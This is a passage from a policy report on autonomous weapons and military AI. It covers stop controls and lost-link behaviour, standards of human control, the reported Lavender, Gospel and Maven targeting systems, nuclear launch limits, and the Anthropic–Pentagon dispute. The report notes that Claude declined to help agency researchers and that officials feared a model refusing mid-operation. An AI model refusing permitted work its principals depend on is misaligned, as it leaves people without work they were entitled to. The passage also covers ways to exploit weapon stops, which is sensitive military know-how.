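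In the ship example, however, the captain can leave the stop control alone, so it endangers the crew only if someone uses it wrongly. Training and a cover over the button can make misuse rare, and a stop that affects only one target or sector limits the damage when misuse happens.

An enemy can exploit a stop more easily when it is automatic. If a weapon breaks off its attack whenever it loses its signal, an enemy can protect itself with a cheap jammer. Sparrow sees a similar problem with a proposal to let autonomous weapons attack only forces that are firing. Troops would soon learn to stop firing when such a weapon came near, which he considers an entirely legitimate tactic. A stop that requires an authenticated command from the operator is harder to exploit, since the enemy would have to forge the command. Designers therefore have to treat the stop command and the lost-link setting as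 separate choices. An army can keep the stop command even if it decides that a lost link should not halt the weapon.

False assurance could undo the benefit even if nobody misuses the control. In the same 1,000 attacks, the stop reduces wrongful attacks from 20 to 10. If commanders trust the stop so much that they launch 2,000 attacks under similar conditions, the number returns to 20. An army can guard against this by approving a weapon based on how it performs when nobody stops it. The stop then adds protection and is not a reason to send the weapon somewhere riskier.

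Premise 4 is therefore convincing for weapons whose strikes can be delayed, such as munitions searching for vehicles, but doubtful for weapons that defend people against fast attacks.

### Premise 5: whether armies would do it anyway

Commanders have good reasons to want weapons they can stop, because one they can't stop may kill their own soldiers or waste an expensive munition on a target that no longer matters. Quéguiner argues that states would keep developing precision weapons because the benefits are primarily military, despite some lawyers' fear that a duty to use them would discourage development. If states would likewise build stops for their military benefits, a mandatory rule may add little. Many governments have also voluntarily promised that their military AI will be "governable".

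But armies do not suffer all the harm from a mistake. A stop needs a data link, which adds weight, uses power, costs money and may reveal the operator's position. The army bears all of these burdens, while much of the benefit goes to civilians and to enemy soldiers who have surrendered. Self-interest gives an army a fairly reliable motive to fit a stop where a runaway weapon would hit its own troops, but a weaker one where it would hit strangers far away. Existing policies do not make up for this, since even the American directive allows some autonomous weapons without a stop.

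An army may also leave out the link if it expects its rival's weapons to operate without one. A common rule could reduce this competitive pressure, but only if each side believes the other is complying. ICRAC (2018), a group of researchers who campaign for arms control on military robots, concedes that armies could easily breach a limit on autonomy and might gain an advantage by doing so, and it therefore wants strong compliance measures. A stop function would be particularly hard to check from outside, because an update can remove it without changing the weapon's appearance. Premise 5 is plausible, but it supports a mandatory rule only if states can find a way to verify compliance.

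### Four test cases

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that critics and regulators should name the particular kind of system they mean, because an objection to one kind often does not apply to another. The argument for stop controls also leads to different conclusions for different weapons.

The first case is a soldier who surrenders after a munition has been launched at his position. Article 41 of the First Additional Protocol protects anyone who is "hors de combat", or out of the fight. This includes a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided that he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It also covers anyone the attacker should have recognised as out of the fight, even if he did not.

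Sparrow, who addresses the ethics of this case but not the law, starts with the US Navy's Mk 48 torpedo, which may run for as long as 40 minutes at maximum range. If the enemy ship surrenders during that time and nobody can abort the torpedo, he considers the result a tragedy but not a war crime, because the ship was a legitimate target at launch. He would treat a tightly constrained autonomous weapon the same way.

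Sparrow is much less sure about a long leash, where no person has checked whether the particular target has surrendered, and says he remains conflicted about such weapons. If attackers owe precautions to each person whose life is at stake, a general estimate that surrender is unlikely may not be enough. He also suggests that if launching the weapon counts as attacking everything it might hit, a longer list of targets makes it more likely that the user is attacking someone who has surrendered, even if the weapon strikes a different position. For example, if each enemy position has an independent 1% chance of surrendering before the weapon arrives, the chance that at least one has surrendered is about 3% with three positions (1 − 0.99³) and about 63% with 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

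*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* is more optimistic. A soldier has to make his surrender clear, so a machine need not guess his intentions. The article maintains that machines can reliably recognise someone who lays down his weapon and raises his hands. Ten years earlier, Sparrow expected this to remain difficult, perhaps for decades. The article also points out that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, so a helicopter crew does not have to recognise an incapacitated soldier whom infantry in the same trench would notice.

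That standard becomes more demanding when the munition carries a camera. An operator who sees the soldier raise his hands has much the same information as infantry would. If her munition has no abort function, she knows that the attack has become unlawful but cannot stop it. The argument for a mandatory stop is strongest here, because the operator has learned the decisive fact and a mistaken abort usually means no more than one missed target. Some soldiers might fake surrender to make her abort, but infantry face the same trick and still have to accept genuine surrenders.

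The difficulty with a ship's missile defence is time rather than the radio link. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains that the user of such a system is on the spot and can deactivate it. The system's targets, munitions in the sky, are also simple enough for the operator to understand what might make it fire. The crew may not have time to stop a particular shot, but they can still switch off the automatic mode before a friendly helicopter takes off. The legal standard is also looser at sea, where the protocol requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses and does not repeat the detailed list in the rest of Article 57.

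For this case, ICRAC proposes that the system should delay firing where a human has time to react and decide, and fire automatically only when imperative safety reasons compel it. This would use the available time better than a stop, because the crew could decide before the first shot. However, the software would have to estimate how long it can safely wait, and if it overestimates, the missile hits.

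The third case is an underwater vehicle out of contact with its operators. Sparrow imagines one with orders to attack all military shipping in a wide area. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a stop command may not reach the vehicle for days, and premise 3 fails. If the war ends in the meantime, the vehicle will keep looking for ships to attack. Its makers could have it surface at set times to check for new orders, but surfacing gives away its position, and there would still be long gaps between checks.

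Limits built in beforehand work better in this case. Sparrow mentions the American CAPTOR, a mine that releases a torpedo. Its designers limited it to attacking submerged enemy submarines. Since a submarine usually surfaces to surrender, there was very little risk of the mine sinking one that had surrendered, and it did not have to recognise surrender.

The danger of a remotely operated gun depends on what it does when it loses its link to the operator. If the gun fires only while it receives a command, losing the link stops it, and nobody needs a stop button. Other weapons have software that takes over when the operator's signal is lost, which Wood and colleagues discuss as a separate role for AI. If a gun had such software, a stop button on the operator's console would have no effect just when the gun began to act without her. A law that required only the button would permit that design,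 so it also has to regulate what the gun does when the link is lost.

### Four possible rules

Lawmakers could respond to these cases with at least four different rules. The table shows how each would work if it were the only one.

| Rule | Soldier who surrenders | Ship's missile defence | Underwater vehicle out of contact | Gun whose link drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A live human stop at all times | Protects him if the operator sees the surrender in time | Crew can switch it off, but often too late for the current shot | Forbids the vehicle | Gun must fall silent |
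| A stop where feasible | Protects him only if the munition has a link | Same as above | No protection | No protection until contact returns |
| A stop or self-neutralisation | Fails if the maker chooses a timer | Crew can switch it off if the maker chooses a stop | Ends the danger after a set time | Depends on how soon the gun disables itself |
| Limits on time and area instead of a stop | Fails inside the limits | Adds little for friendly aircraft nearby | Confines the danger but does not remove it | Fails inside the limits |

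A rule requiring a live stop control at all times would give the most protection and forbid the most weapons. Read literally, it would outlaw fire-and-forget missiles, many torpedoes and artillery shells. Its drafters would have to exempt munitions that a person aims at a chosen target and that arrive quickly. The rule would also ban underwater vehicles that search for targets on their own, which the drafters would have to either intend or accept.

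Requiring a stop only where feasible avoids these results but has the same loophole as Senator Kelly's bill, since a maker can leave out the data link and then claim that a stop is not feasible. Making the state record its reasons would help, but the rule would also have to exclude reasons based only on convenience or cost.

A rule that requires either a stop or self-neutralisation is flawed because a munition with only a timer would satisfy it, and the timer would not protect someone who surrendered before it ran out. Makers would probably choose the timer where it was cheaper, even for munitions that could easily have had both.

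Limits on time and area work without any contact with an operator, which makes them the best of the four rules for the underwater vehicle. Jensen quotes a suggestion that munitions with a restricted range, such as the Harpy NG, offer an element of control without needing human monitoring. But these limits don't protect people who surrender or wander into the area while the weapon is active.

Combining these rules would cover more than any one of them alone. Every weapon that selects targets after activation would have limits on time and area, and a self-neutralisation mechanism if it could outlast them. It would also have a human stop unless the state had shown that one was impracticable. Remotely operated guns would hold fire when contact failed. This conclusion is narrower than the original argument's, because it requires a stop only where users can receive information and send commands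 during the attack.

Even the combination does not protect a soldier who surrenders to a weapon that is out of contact. Restricting what such weapons may attack would help. ICRAC would never allow them to engage human targets autonomously, but the crews of tanks and ships also surrender. Sparrow thinks the most promising approach is to confine autonomous weapons to kinds of warfare in which surrender is rare or easy to recognise. A tank crew usually surrenders by turning the turret to the rear, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the vehicle, and he thinks a machine could plausibly learn to recognise this.

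## Limits on AI in decisions to use lethal force

A stop control lets a person break off an attack that has already begun. By then, software may have found the target, scored it and sent it to an officer for approval. If the officer approves whatever the software proposes, requiring a human decision provides no protection. Limits on AI in lethal decisions therefore have to specify which tasks software may do, what the people doing the rest must know, and what they must be able to refuse.

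### The work software can take over

Suppose an intelligence officer is looking for the commanders of a militia in a city. Software can help her with six tasks:

1. Detecting: it searches drone video, phone records and intercepted messages for signs of militia activity.
2. Identifying: it links those signs to a person or building and adds a label, such as "commander".
3. Ranking: it scores the candidates, and those with the highest scores become nominations for attack.
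4. Recommending a weapon: it matches each target with an available aircraft and bomb.
5. Estimating civilian harm: it predicts how many civilians the attack would kill or injure.
6. Timing the shot: it picks the moment to strike, perhaps when the commander arrives home.

Detecting and identifying are matters of fact, so testers can compare the software's answers with the truth. Ranking also requires a policy choice about how high a score makes a person a target. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 would add names to the list, and the added names would usually include a larger share of mistakes than the names already on it. An officer who later approves the names one by one cannot change the threshold.

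Software that estimates civilian harm is older than today's AI. American planners used computer models of blast damage during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Such a model can estimate how many people will die, but a person still has to judge whether that number is excessive for the military advantage. Misidentifying a target can also make the estimate wrong. If the software has labelled a shopkeeper as a commander and predicts that a small missile will kill only him, it will estimate zero civilian deaths instead of one.

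Wood and colleagues distinguish software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets. Either could mistake a shopkeeper for a combatant, but software that nominates targets may also let people leave the decision about who should die to the software. Wood and colleagues think this worry applies less to weapons that choose their own targets than to decision-support systems. If they are right, a law that covers only autonomous weapons misses some of the problem.

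### Lavender and Gospel

In April 2024 the magazine +972 published an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system the army had allegedly used in Gaza to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. The data behind it included some civil defence workers. Fortune could not verify the claims.

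According to the extract in Longreads, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm the target was a man. The system was reportedly wrong in about 10% of cases. Common Dreams quoted a source whom +972 called B., who spoke of verifying a target "for just a few seconds". The 20-second figure describes one officer's practice, and nobody has published records of how long reviews took across the army.

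The army disputes this account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it says that the computer's output is only advisory and that people make the key targeting decisions. In its statement at the time, the army also denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

In both accounts, a person approved each strike. The accounts differ on how much that person checked, and on whether Lavender only organised information or in effect chose whom to target.

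If the reported figures are right, the system wrongly marked 3,700 people, or 10% of the 37,000 names on its list. The 10% must refer to the list, because a 10% error rate across Gaza's population of roughly 2.2 million would have produced about 220,000 wrong names, far more than the list contained. The reports do not establish how many people on the list the army attacked, so the 3,700 is not a count of deaths.

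Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Twenty officers working eight hours a day would finish early on the second day. At ten minutes a name, they would need about 39 days. In a war that lasted many months, there would have been time for longer checks, at least for targets that were not about to disappear. A check that only confirms the target is male can catch women whom the system marked by mistake, but not men it marked by mistake.

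Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. In November 2023, the army described it as a system that recommends targets to human analysts. Wood and colleagues note that Israel has likened Gospel to a glorified Excel sheet and maintains that a person must approve every strike. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that an AI system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, compared with about 50 a year previously. The Conversation repeats more serious allegations from +972's sources that Gospel generated targets "almost automatically" and that another system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when people on Lavender's list returned home, often to their families.

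### The Maven Smart System

The American company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps US forces manage targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to use computer vision to sort drone footage. Google worked on the project but, after employees protested, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract.

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven. In a 2024 report, she found that about 20 people could do targeting work comparable to that of some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people split those decisions evenly and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

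US officials have confirmed some uses of AI in combat. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find targets for air strikes in the Middle East that month. During the 2026 campaign against Iran, the command's leader, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI tools helped his forces sift data and that humans made the final decisions about what to shoot.

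The Washington Post, citing unnamed people, reported in March 2026 that Maven had suggested and ranked targets in Iran with the help of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after its talks with the company had collapsed. According to *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), other reports credited AI with letting the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time.

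*Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, cites reports linking military AI to serious civilian harm in Iran and Gaza. Such a link does not establish that software caused a particular death. Outdated intelligence can put the wrong building on a target list with or without AI, and only investigators with access to the records could tell which step failed.

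| System | What officials have acknowledged | What unnamed sources allege |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender | A database helps officers cross-reference intelligence; people decide | 37,000 marked people, about 10% of them wrongly, and checks of about 20 seconds |
| Gospel | It recommends targets to analysts | It generates targets almost automatically |
| Maven | Computer vision helped find targets in 2024 | It suggested and ranked targets in Iran in 2026 |

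### Three standards for human involvement

An officer approving nominations on such a system might see a name, a photograph, a map and a score of 87, with hundreds more names waiting. She might spend 20 seconds confirming that the person is a man, then authorise the strike. A human would have decided, but it is doubtful that her decision would have protected anyone. Her decision would be judged differently under three standards.

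#### Meaningful human control

According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the British group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in UK weapons. The phrase has no agreed definition, but Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that recur in attempts to define it: operators need training and clear information; they need a way to intervene and enough time to use it; engineers have to test the system until it works predictably; and someone has to be accountable for the system from design to retirement.

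The officer lacks at least two of these. She can refuse a nomination, but she cannot tell from the score why the system selected this man, and 20 seconds is too little time to find out.

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, published a more exact account with two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and use it. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what the system can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects. Liu and Xu explain that both conditions build on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process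 that is their own and responds to reasons.

If the man on the screen is a civil defence worker, that is a decisive reason not to attack him. If this fact is in his file but neither lowers his score nor reaches the officer in time, the system fails the tracking condition. It may still meet the tracing condition, because although the officer doesn't know how often the system is wrong, the commander who set the threshold might, and might accept responsibility for it.

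The Delft account does not require a person to approve each target. An autonomous gun that attacks only missiles over open sea could satisfy both conditions, while a strike on the civil defence worker would fail to satisfy them even if a person approved it. Campaigners who treat human approval as the essence of meaningful control therefore cannot easily rely on this account.

#### Appropriate levels of human judgment

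The American requirement in Directive 3000.09 is much easier to satisfy because it applies to how engineers design weapons. If the officer's strike uses a guided bomb, she has selected the target, and the bomb's design allows her to exercise judgment. The directive sets no minimum time for that judgment and does not cover the software that proposed the man as a target.

Defenders of the flexible wording can argue that 20 seconds may be enough for the officer's final look if analysts, lawyers and a commander have already exercised judgment. This argument is reasonable for a strike that a team has prepared for days, but it is less convincing for a list of thousands of people, because few of them can have received such attention.

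#### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" instead, which relies on the aim and limits a commander sets in advance, including when the machine must report back. They took the term from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who used it for bounded instructions modelled on the advance care directives that patients write for their doctors.

In their worked example, a robot vehicle evacuates a wounded soldier to hospital under orders to report any change of route that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour. The robot asks for guidance, but its message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. When contact returns, the commander approves the detour.

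The result is sensible because a short delay does little harm and the soldier, the commander and the medics all want the same outcome. This reasoning does not extend to lethal missions. Suppose a commander orders a weapon to refer any target scoring below 90 for approval, and during a radio failure it attacks a man with a score of 85. If the score was wrong, approving the attack afterwards does not undo the harm to him. When people's lives depend on a limit, the machine should not be able to relax it without permission.

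In the officer's case, this standard applies mainly to her commander. If he adopted the list without asking about its error rate or setting rules for checking it, he failed to exercise command. If he knowingly accepted a 10% error rate and 20-second checks, he did exercise command, although his choice may have been unlawful. The standard is useful for identifying who is accountable for a decision, but it does little to protect the people on the list.

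#### Measuring whether a review works

None of the three standards sets a minimum time in seconds, and such a minimum would be a poor rule by itself. Even 20 minutes is too little if the screen shows only a score. Measuring how many wrong nominations the officers catch would be better. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons among those of real bags. An army could mix files it knows to be wrong into the list and count how many the officers reject. Experiments on automation bias suggest that officers would often do poorly on this test.

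Human review could greatly reduce the number of people wrongly marked for attack. Suppose officers reviewing the reported Lavender list caught half of its 3,700 errors and wrongly rejected 5% of its 33,300 correct names. They would remove 1,850 errors and 1,665 correct names, leaving 33,485 names. The share of wrong names would fall from 10% to 5.5%, but 1,850 people would still be wrongly marked for attack.

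#### Where each limit falls

Some proposals set limits based on the type of target. Stop Killer Robots, the ICRC and ICRAC want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would not cover Lavender, even if every allegation about it is true, because an officer approved each name.

| Limit | Where it falls among the six tasks | What software may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Mainly between ranking and the attack, where a person must understand the nomination and be able to refuse it | Detect, identify, rank and advise |
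| Appropriate levels of human judgment | On the use of force as a whole, with no task reserved for people | Potentially all six |
| Meaningful human command | Before detection starts, when a commander sets the aim and limits | All six, within those limits |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | On selecting and attacking a person without human approval | All six if a person approves the target; all six against equipment |

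### Why limit what software decides

One argument for such limits is based on human dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that a human being should deliberate before another is killed, and that a machine cannot make that decision with any understanding of what it means. On this view, even a perfectly accurate machine would wrong the person it killed.

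Critics reply that armies already kill people whom nobody has considered individually. An artillery crew shelling a trench knows nothing about the soldiers in it, and a soldier in the trench has more reason to care about surviving than about who or what chose him. The dignity argument has more force when software scores people by their contacts and habits, because the attacker then claims to have judged each person individually when nobody has. If dignity requires deliberation, an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds hardly provides it, so anyone who relies on this argument should object to rubber-stamped nominations as well as to autonomous weapons.

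A second argument is that delegation leaves nobody who can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful death. The programmers did not choose the victim, the commander could not predict the error, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of this argument in 2007. Hepworth and colleagues reject it, arguing that people always make the decisions that lead to a system's deployment and remain responsible for them.

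They are right that such people exist, but it is hard in practice to show that any one of them did enough to deserve blame. In the civil defence worker's case, the engineers can point to the commander who set the threshold, the commander can point to the officer who approved the name, and the officer can point to the score. It would help to assign duties in advance, with one named person signing for the threshold and another for the quality of the checks, so that investigators would know whom to question.

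The third argument is that a flawed model repeats the same mistake wherever an army uses it, while a careless analyst may misjudge only their own cases. Supporters of AI answer that repetition also makes mistakes easier to find and correct, since engineers can repair one model faster than an army can retrain thousands of analysts. But they can correct these mistakes only if somebody investigates strikes and reports the results to them. An army that counts everyone it kills as a militant will never discover that its software is wrong, and if it trains the next version on those records, that version may repeat the error.

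### Why leave more to software

Supporters of delegation argue that machines may come to identify targets more accurately than people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself and does not act from fear or anger. If they are right, requiring human judgment could lead to the deaths of innocent people.

There is little public evidence about accuracy. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks about 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's rate could fall below 30% in snow. Computer vision has improved since then, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems, but they do show that accuracy depends on conditions. It is easier to tell a tank from a truck than a militant from a neighbour who phones him often, and investigators may never learn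 after a strike whether the person targeted was a militant.

More accurate targeting may not reduce the number of wrongful attacks if it also produces more targets. Suppose human analysts produce 1,000 targets, of which 20% are wrong, and software produces 10,000, of which 10% are wrong. The error rate has halved, but the number of wrong targets has risen from 200 to 1,000. An army could avoid this by keeping the number of strikes the same and using the time saved for better checks, though armies usually buy such software to find targets faster.

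Speed is a good argument for delegating decisions to AI when missiles are approaching a ship. Hepworth and colleagues warn more generally that direct human control can cancel the advantage of deciding faster than the enemy. But many targets do not require a decision in seconds. A house can be struck an hour later, and if a suspect goes home every night, the army can usually take another evening to check who he is.

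Software could save civilians, which is the strongest argument against limits. It could compare weapons and suggest a smaller bomb, or detect that a playground empties at six o'clock. A limit on delegation would not prevent these uses, because none of them requires giving up human approval. Whether civilians benefit depends on the instructions the software is given. Software that tracks a suspect could show an army when he is alone on an empty road, but according to +972's sources, the Israeli army used such software to find out when suspects had gone home.

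These arguments support different limits for different tasks. Software that searches video or compares weapons can help protect civilians if people can check its results. It is much harder to justify letting software determine which people are lawful targets, because errors are difficult to detect and there is often time for a proper review.

### Nuclear launch and bills in Congress

Governments agree most widely on human control of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated as policy that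 AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a nuclear order requires positive human action.

The word "informing" extends the American commitment beyond who gives the final order to the warnings and analysis that reach the president, where a false detection could mislead him. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, an expectation that did not come from the satellite data.

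A limit on AI in nuclear decisions is easier to accept than one on ordinary strikes. Nuclear decisions are extremely rare, so careful human review does not create a backlog of thousands of cases. A country whose submarines could survive a first strike can also wait before it responds.

Two bills in Congress would go further. The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which Senator Edward Markey and several representatives introduced in 2023, would bar federal funding for a nuclear launch by an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control, defined as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, place and manner of use. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons and restrict autonomous weapons that kill without human authorisation. Neither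 bill has become law, and the Senate's draft defence act keeps the directive's more flexible wording.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also set limits by contract. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree, but it refused on 26 February.

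Amodei said publicly that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. His objection was therefore based on the risk of error, and better models could in principle remove it, though they would not remove an objection based on dignity.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. The published wording bars the use of its system to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than Anthropic's because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target, and the department can rewrite the directive. Anthropic's prohibition would have stayed the same if the policy changed.

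On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. The government normally reserves that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker. The department issued decisions under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for the company. She found the designation invalid under the statute and an unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

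On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes the different results largely to the wording of the laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person", so both rulings can stand even though the facts are the same.

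Two incidents helped persuade the appeals court, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had declined to help researchers at one agency with their questions, and Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. The court found it reasonable for the Department of War to fear that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law required malicious intent, which nobody had shown.

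The government in effect worries that the model could stop an operation without a commander's order. That is reasonable for a system that soldiers depend on, but the government's other arguments also support caution about the model's outputs. In the California case, its lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If the department therefore cannot rule out an unexpected refusal, it will also have difficulty ensuring that the model does not nominate the wrong target.

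On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. The court does not seem to have announced a decision yet.

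The two sides still describe the restrictions differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. His description is much broader than the two prohibitions in the court's account. It would rule out most of the six targeting tasks, while a ban on lethal autonomous warfare still allows software to find and rank targets for people to approve. The reported use of Claude in Iran would be consistent with the court's narrower description.

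A contractual limit binds only one supplier, and the Pentagon can buy from another. The supplier may also be unable to see how a customer doing classified work uses its model. Such limits can make a government explain why it wants a power, but they cannot replace a law that applies to every supplier and to the army's own software.

### What the public accepts

In January 2026, the polling firm Ipsos asked 9,000 people to rate six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). It surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Jungherr and colleagues designed the questions to vary by whether the use was lethal and how much the software did without people.

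In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones. The gap was larger in Europe than in China and Taiwan. Among the lethal uses, support was highest for identifying potential targets for future air strikes, lower for suggesting attack options during combat, and lowest for a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. That last use was the least popular of all six in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

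People who agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control were no less supportive of military AI overall. The standardised association was −0.02, where zero means none. The association with support for the fully autonomous lethal system alone was −0.17. Believing that AI benefits society predicted support for that system much more strongly, at 0.74. So many people seem to judge even autonomous weapons partly by what they think of AI in general.

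The survey used only one scenario for each combination of lethality and automation, so some of the differences may come from the wording. Calling the autonomous system defensive probably raised support for it. The question about air strikes did not include error rates or how long anyone would check the targets, so respondents who approved of the strikes would not necessarily accept a 20-second review.

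## The Geneva negotiations on human control and deactivation

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which meets in Geneva under the CCW, has produced the closest thing to a common international text on autonomous weapons. The group decides by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 parties can block proposed wording. In September 2026 it agreed on a set of non-binding "elements" for a future instrument. Drafts of the elements included a clause on deactivating autonomous weapons, but a weapon could have met it without having a control that a person could use. It is uncertain whether the adopted version includes the clause and, if so, how it is worded.

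### Which weapons the text covers

In 2024 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a working draft that delegates called the rolling text, and he revised it until the group finished its work. Its "characterisation" of LAWS expressly leaves room for later changes. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks.

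An earlier version, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, had only "select and engage", like the US directive. Whether to include "identify" was one of the most disputed questions at the September 2025 session. Adding it narrows the definition, because a weapon must then perform all three functions to count as a LAWS. Suppose a person labels every vehicle in the road robot's camera picture, and the robot then selects and engages some of the labelled army trucks without an operator. Its maker could argue that it is not a LAWS because a person did the identifying.

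Two notes in the December text rule out other grounds for excluding a weapon from the class. A weapon still counts if an operator sets the parameters of its targets, for example by telling a robot to attack only trucks. It also counts if someone uses it only to damage objects or cause injury, despite the word "lethal" in the name.

By the final session, in September 2026, the characterisation was paragraph 25 of the draft report and used the words "is capable of". On the last evening, before the group adopted the report, in den Bosch stated for the record how he understood this paragraph. His statement is in a United Nations transcript. The UN makes these transcripts by automatic speech recognition and does not treat them as official records, so this report paraphrases statements from the session.

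In den Bosch explained that the test is what a system can do, not its primary function or intended purpose. The group had considered proposals based on function and purpose but had not adopted them. A manufacturer therefore could not avoid the LAWS label by describing an armed drone as mainly a reconnaissance aircraft. A naval gun with a manual and an automatic mode would presumably count in both modes, which is also how the Pentagon's review process treats such weapons. An operator's orders may keep Anduril's Altius drones semi-autonomous under the US directive, but the drones would probably count as LAWS if they are technically able to attack without an operator choosing the target. It is less clear whether a weapon counts if it has the necessary sensors but needs a software update before it can choose targets.

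He also explained the expression "specific group of targets", which the drafters had added to the same paragraph. It means a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they give the system only a category, and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the weapon is still a LAWS. The US directive draws almost the same line between the three trucks parked at the bend and any truck on the road. On this reading, the drones in the earlier example that search for scattered tanks would count as LAWS if they attack any tank they find, even though a person had picked out the original formation.

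The chair's explanation is evidence of what the group meant, but it is not part of the text. No delegation disputed it when he asked for comments. Only Türkiye spoke, mostly about other paragraphs, and it called the characterisation descriptive and open to future understandings.

### Prohibitions and measures

The December text prohibits the use of a LAWS in three situations:

- the weapon is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or is otherwise incapable of lawful use;
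- its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as humanitarian law requires;
- its users direct it against civilians or civilian objects.

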